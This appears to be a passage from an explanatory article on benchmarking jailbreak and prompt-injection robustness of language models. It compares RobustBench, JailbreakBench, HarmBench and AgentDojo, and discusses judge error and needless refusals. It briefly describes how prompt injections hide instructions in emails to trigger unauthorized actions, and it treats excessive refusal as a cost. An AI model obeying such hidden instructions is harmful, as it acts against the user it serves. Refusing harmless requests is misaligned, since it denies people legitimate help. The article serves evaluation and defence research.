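| What counts as a successful attack | The predicted label is wrong | A judge considers the reply harmful |
| Main score | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
| Price of a defence | Lower clean accuracy | Needless refusals and less useful answers |
| Object of the test | A fixed network | Often an online service that can change without notice |

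The limit on changes to an input disappears for language models because the goal no longer depends on an original input. An altered cat picture must still show a cat, but the developer of a language model wants no harmful reply to any text. Rando and colleagues note that some attackers can even change the model itself by training it further. This would be pointless in image classification, because an attacker who can retrain the classifier can simply make it inaccurate.

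A limit on the attacker's effort can partly replace the limit on perturbation size, ε. An evaluator can fix how many attempts an attacker may make and report the success rate at that limit. Without such a limit, success rates are hard to compare, because a low rate may only mean that the attacker stopped early.

The judge introduces a kind of error that RobustBench does not have. A dataset supplies the correct label for each picture, so a successful attack on a classifier is proof of a failure. For free text, evaluators usually ask another language model whether the reply is harmful. Suppose that the true attack success rate is s, that the judge misses a share m of the harmful replies, and that it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The measured rate is then

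$$\hat{s} = s\,(1-m) + (1-s)\,f$$

If a judge misses 20% of successful attacks and counts 10% of failed attacks as successes, a model with a true attack success rate of 20% gets a measured rate of 24%, and a model with a true rate of 2% gets 11.4%. A tenfold difference in true rates therefore appears as roughly a twofold difference in measured rates. The judge's errors can also push the measured rate above or below the true rate, whereas an attack on an image classifier can only underestimate the true rate.

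For language models, needless refusals are the counterpart of lost clean accuracy. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so a leaderboard also needs to report how often models refuse harmless requests. This is harder to measure than clean accuracy, because people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks and disagree about which refusals are justified. Rando and colleagues cite OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, as one attempt.

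### JailbreakBench and HarmBench

JailbreakBench and HarmBench are two of the best-known benchmarks for such measurements. JailbreakBench comes closest to a successor of RobustBench, and at least five of RobustBench's eight authors also worked on it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a dissertation by another of its designers, describes its set of 100 unwanted behaviours, divided equally into ten categories. The designers chose these behaviours with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. For each combination of attack and target model, JailbreakBench reports the attack success rate, as judged by the language model Llama-3-70B. It also reports the attacker's effort, measured by the average number of queries and tokens (short pieces of text) that the attack used.

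Scores based on only 100 behaviours are imprecise. If the behaviours were a random sample, a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 5 points, ten times that of a score near 50% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 images. Two models' scores would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, though comparing their results behaviour by behaviour could detect a smaller difference. The designers chose the behaviours by hand, so generalizing to other requests adds uncertainty that this calculation leaves out.

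Robey also tests six judges on 100 prompts and replies, using the majority vote of three expert annotators as the reference. He reports agreement, false positives and false negatives, which the formula above requires. RobustBench didn't need such a test because CIFAR-10 came with labels.

HarmBench covers more combinations, with 18 attack methods and 33 target models according to Talluri. Giving each model a single rank requires a rule for combining its results across many attacks. The average and the worst case can give very different impressions, as they did for image classifiers in MultiRobustBench. AutoAttack avoids this choice because its score is already the worst case over its four attacks.

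Talluri's 2026 review still presents both benchmarks as standard tools and describes JailbreakBench's public collection of attack and defence material as evolving. But continued citation is weak evidence that their rankings are up to date. RobustBench is also still widely used, although its CIFAR-10 table has no entry dated after 2024.

Some attacks on language models can be scored more exactly. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as an email. The attack succeeds if the model carries out a particular unauthorized action, which a program can check without a judge. AgentDojo tests this with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. Talluri reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 69% of the tasks normally and 45% under attack, figures that resemble clean and robust accuracy. Rando and colleagues consider such tests more rigorous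 but limited, because new tasks take a lot of work to add and the environments are simulated.

### The dispute over measuring progress

Rando and colleagues argue that the shift to language models has made problems in adversarial machine learning harder to define, solve and evaluate, which makes progress harder to achieve and to recognise. Their paper's full title says that adversarial machine learning for language models "Is Not Making Any Progress". They identify seven difficulties, and jailbreaks involve all of them except telling apart individual pieces of training data, which matters for privacy.

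Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to automate than attacks on image classifiers. An attacker of an image classifier can follow the gradient, and automatic methods find worse cases than people do. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't change it in small steps that raise the loss, and "harmful" has no formula to maximise. They report that human experts still find stronger attacks on language models than automatic methods do. A language-model leaderboard therefore has no equivalent of AutoAttack, a fixed program that comes close to the best known result on most image classifiers.

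The same lack of a definition also affects defences. Adversarial training relies on a precise inner problem, which is to find the worst change within ε. Developers of language models can train against known attacks, but they cannot define the full set of attacks that the model should withstand.

Some evaluations count every reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the one judging them can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful replies as the judge. Many important models are also available only as online services, and their owners may change them without announcement. This makes it hard to repeat a test or compare results from different years.

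Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their position:

- **The field is finally working on the right problem.** Small-norm robustness was always a simplification. Researchers could invent similar limits for text, such as a maximum length for the attacker's addition, but have mostly preferred to study real attackers. On this view, the problem was always this hard and the old benchmark concealed it.
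- **Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks.** A classifier must label guacamole as guacamole and still never label a cat that way, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. The reply is that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, including a series of harmless-looking answers.
- **Layers of protection may be enough.** Companies surround their models with filters and other safeguards, and Rando and colleagues accept that these protect users. Their concern is that outsiders cannot test a complex, secret system rigorously, so its weaknesses may stay unknown until someone exploits them.
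- **Newer models are harder to attack.** They grant that this may be generally true, but distinguish average resistance from the worst case, which they think has barely improved.

The last objection exposes a weakness in their title. If average resistance has improved, there has been some progress, and difficulty in measuring any further progress is not evidence that there was none. Their case is also mainly conceptual. They do not track a fixed set of attacks across successive models, which would be the closest equivalent to RobustBench's record series. The distinction between average and worst-case resistance still matters because an attacker needs only one method that works. MultiRobustBench shows that the two can differ widely even for small image classifiers.

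They propose keeping two kinds of work separate. Showing that a deployed system can cause harm is useful even when nobody can define the harm exactly. Researchers seeking scientific understanding should instead choose narrow, formal problems, as the field once did with norm limits, so that they can compare methods and build on earlier results. Evidence from OODRobustBench suggests that a narrow test can rank methods reliably for attacks similar to its own. Researchers would have to test other attacks one by one to see whether the ranking still holds.
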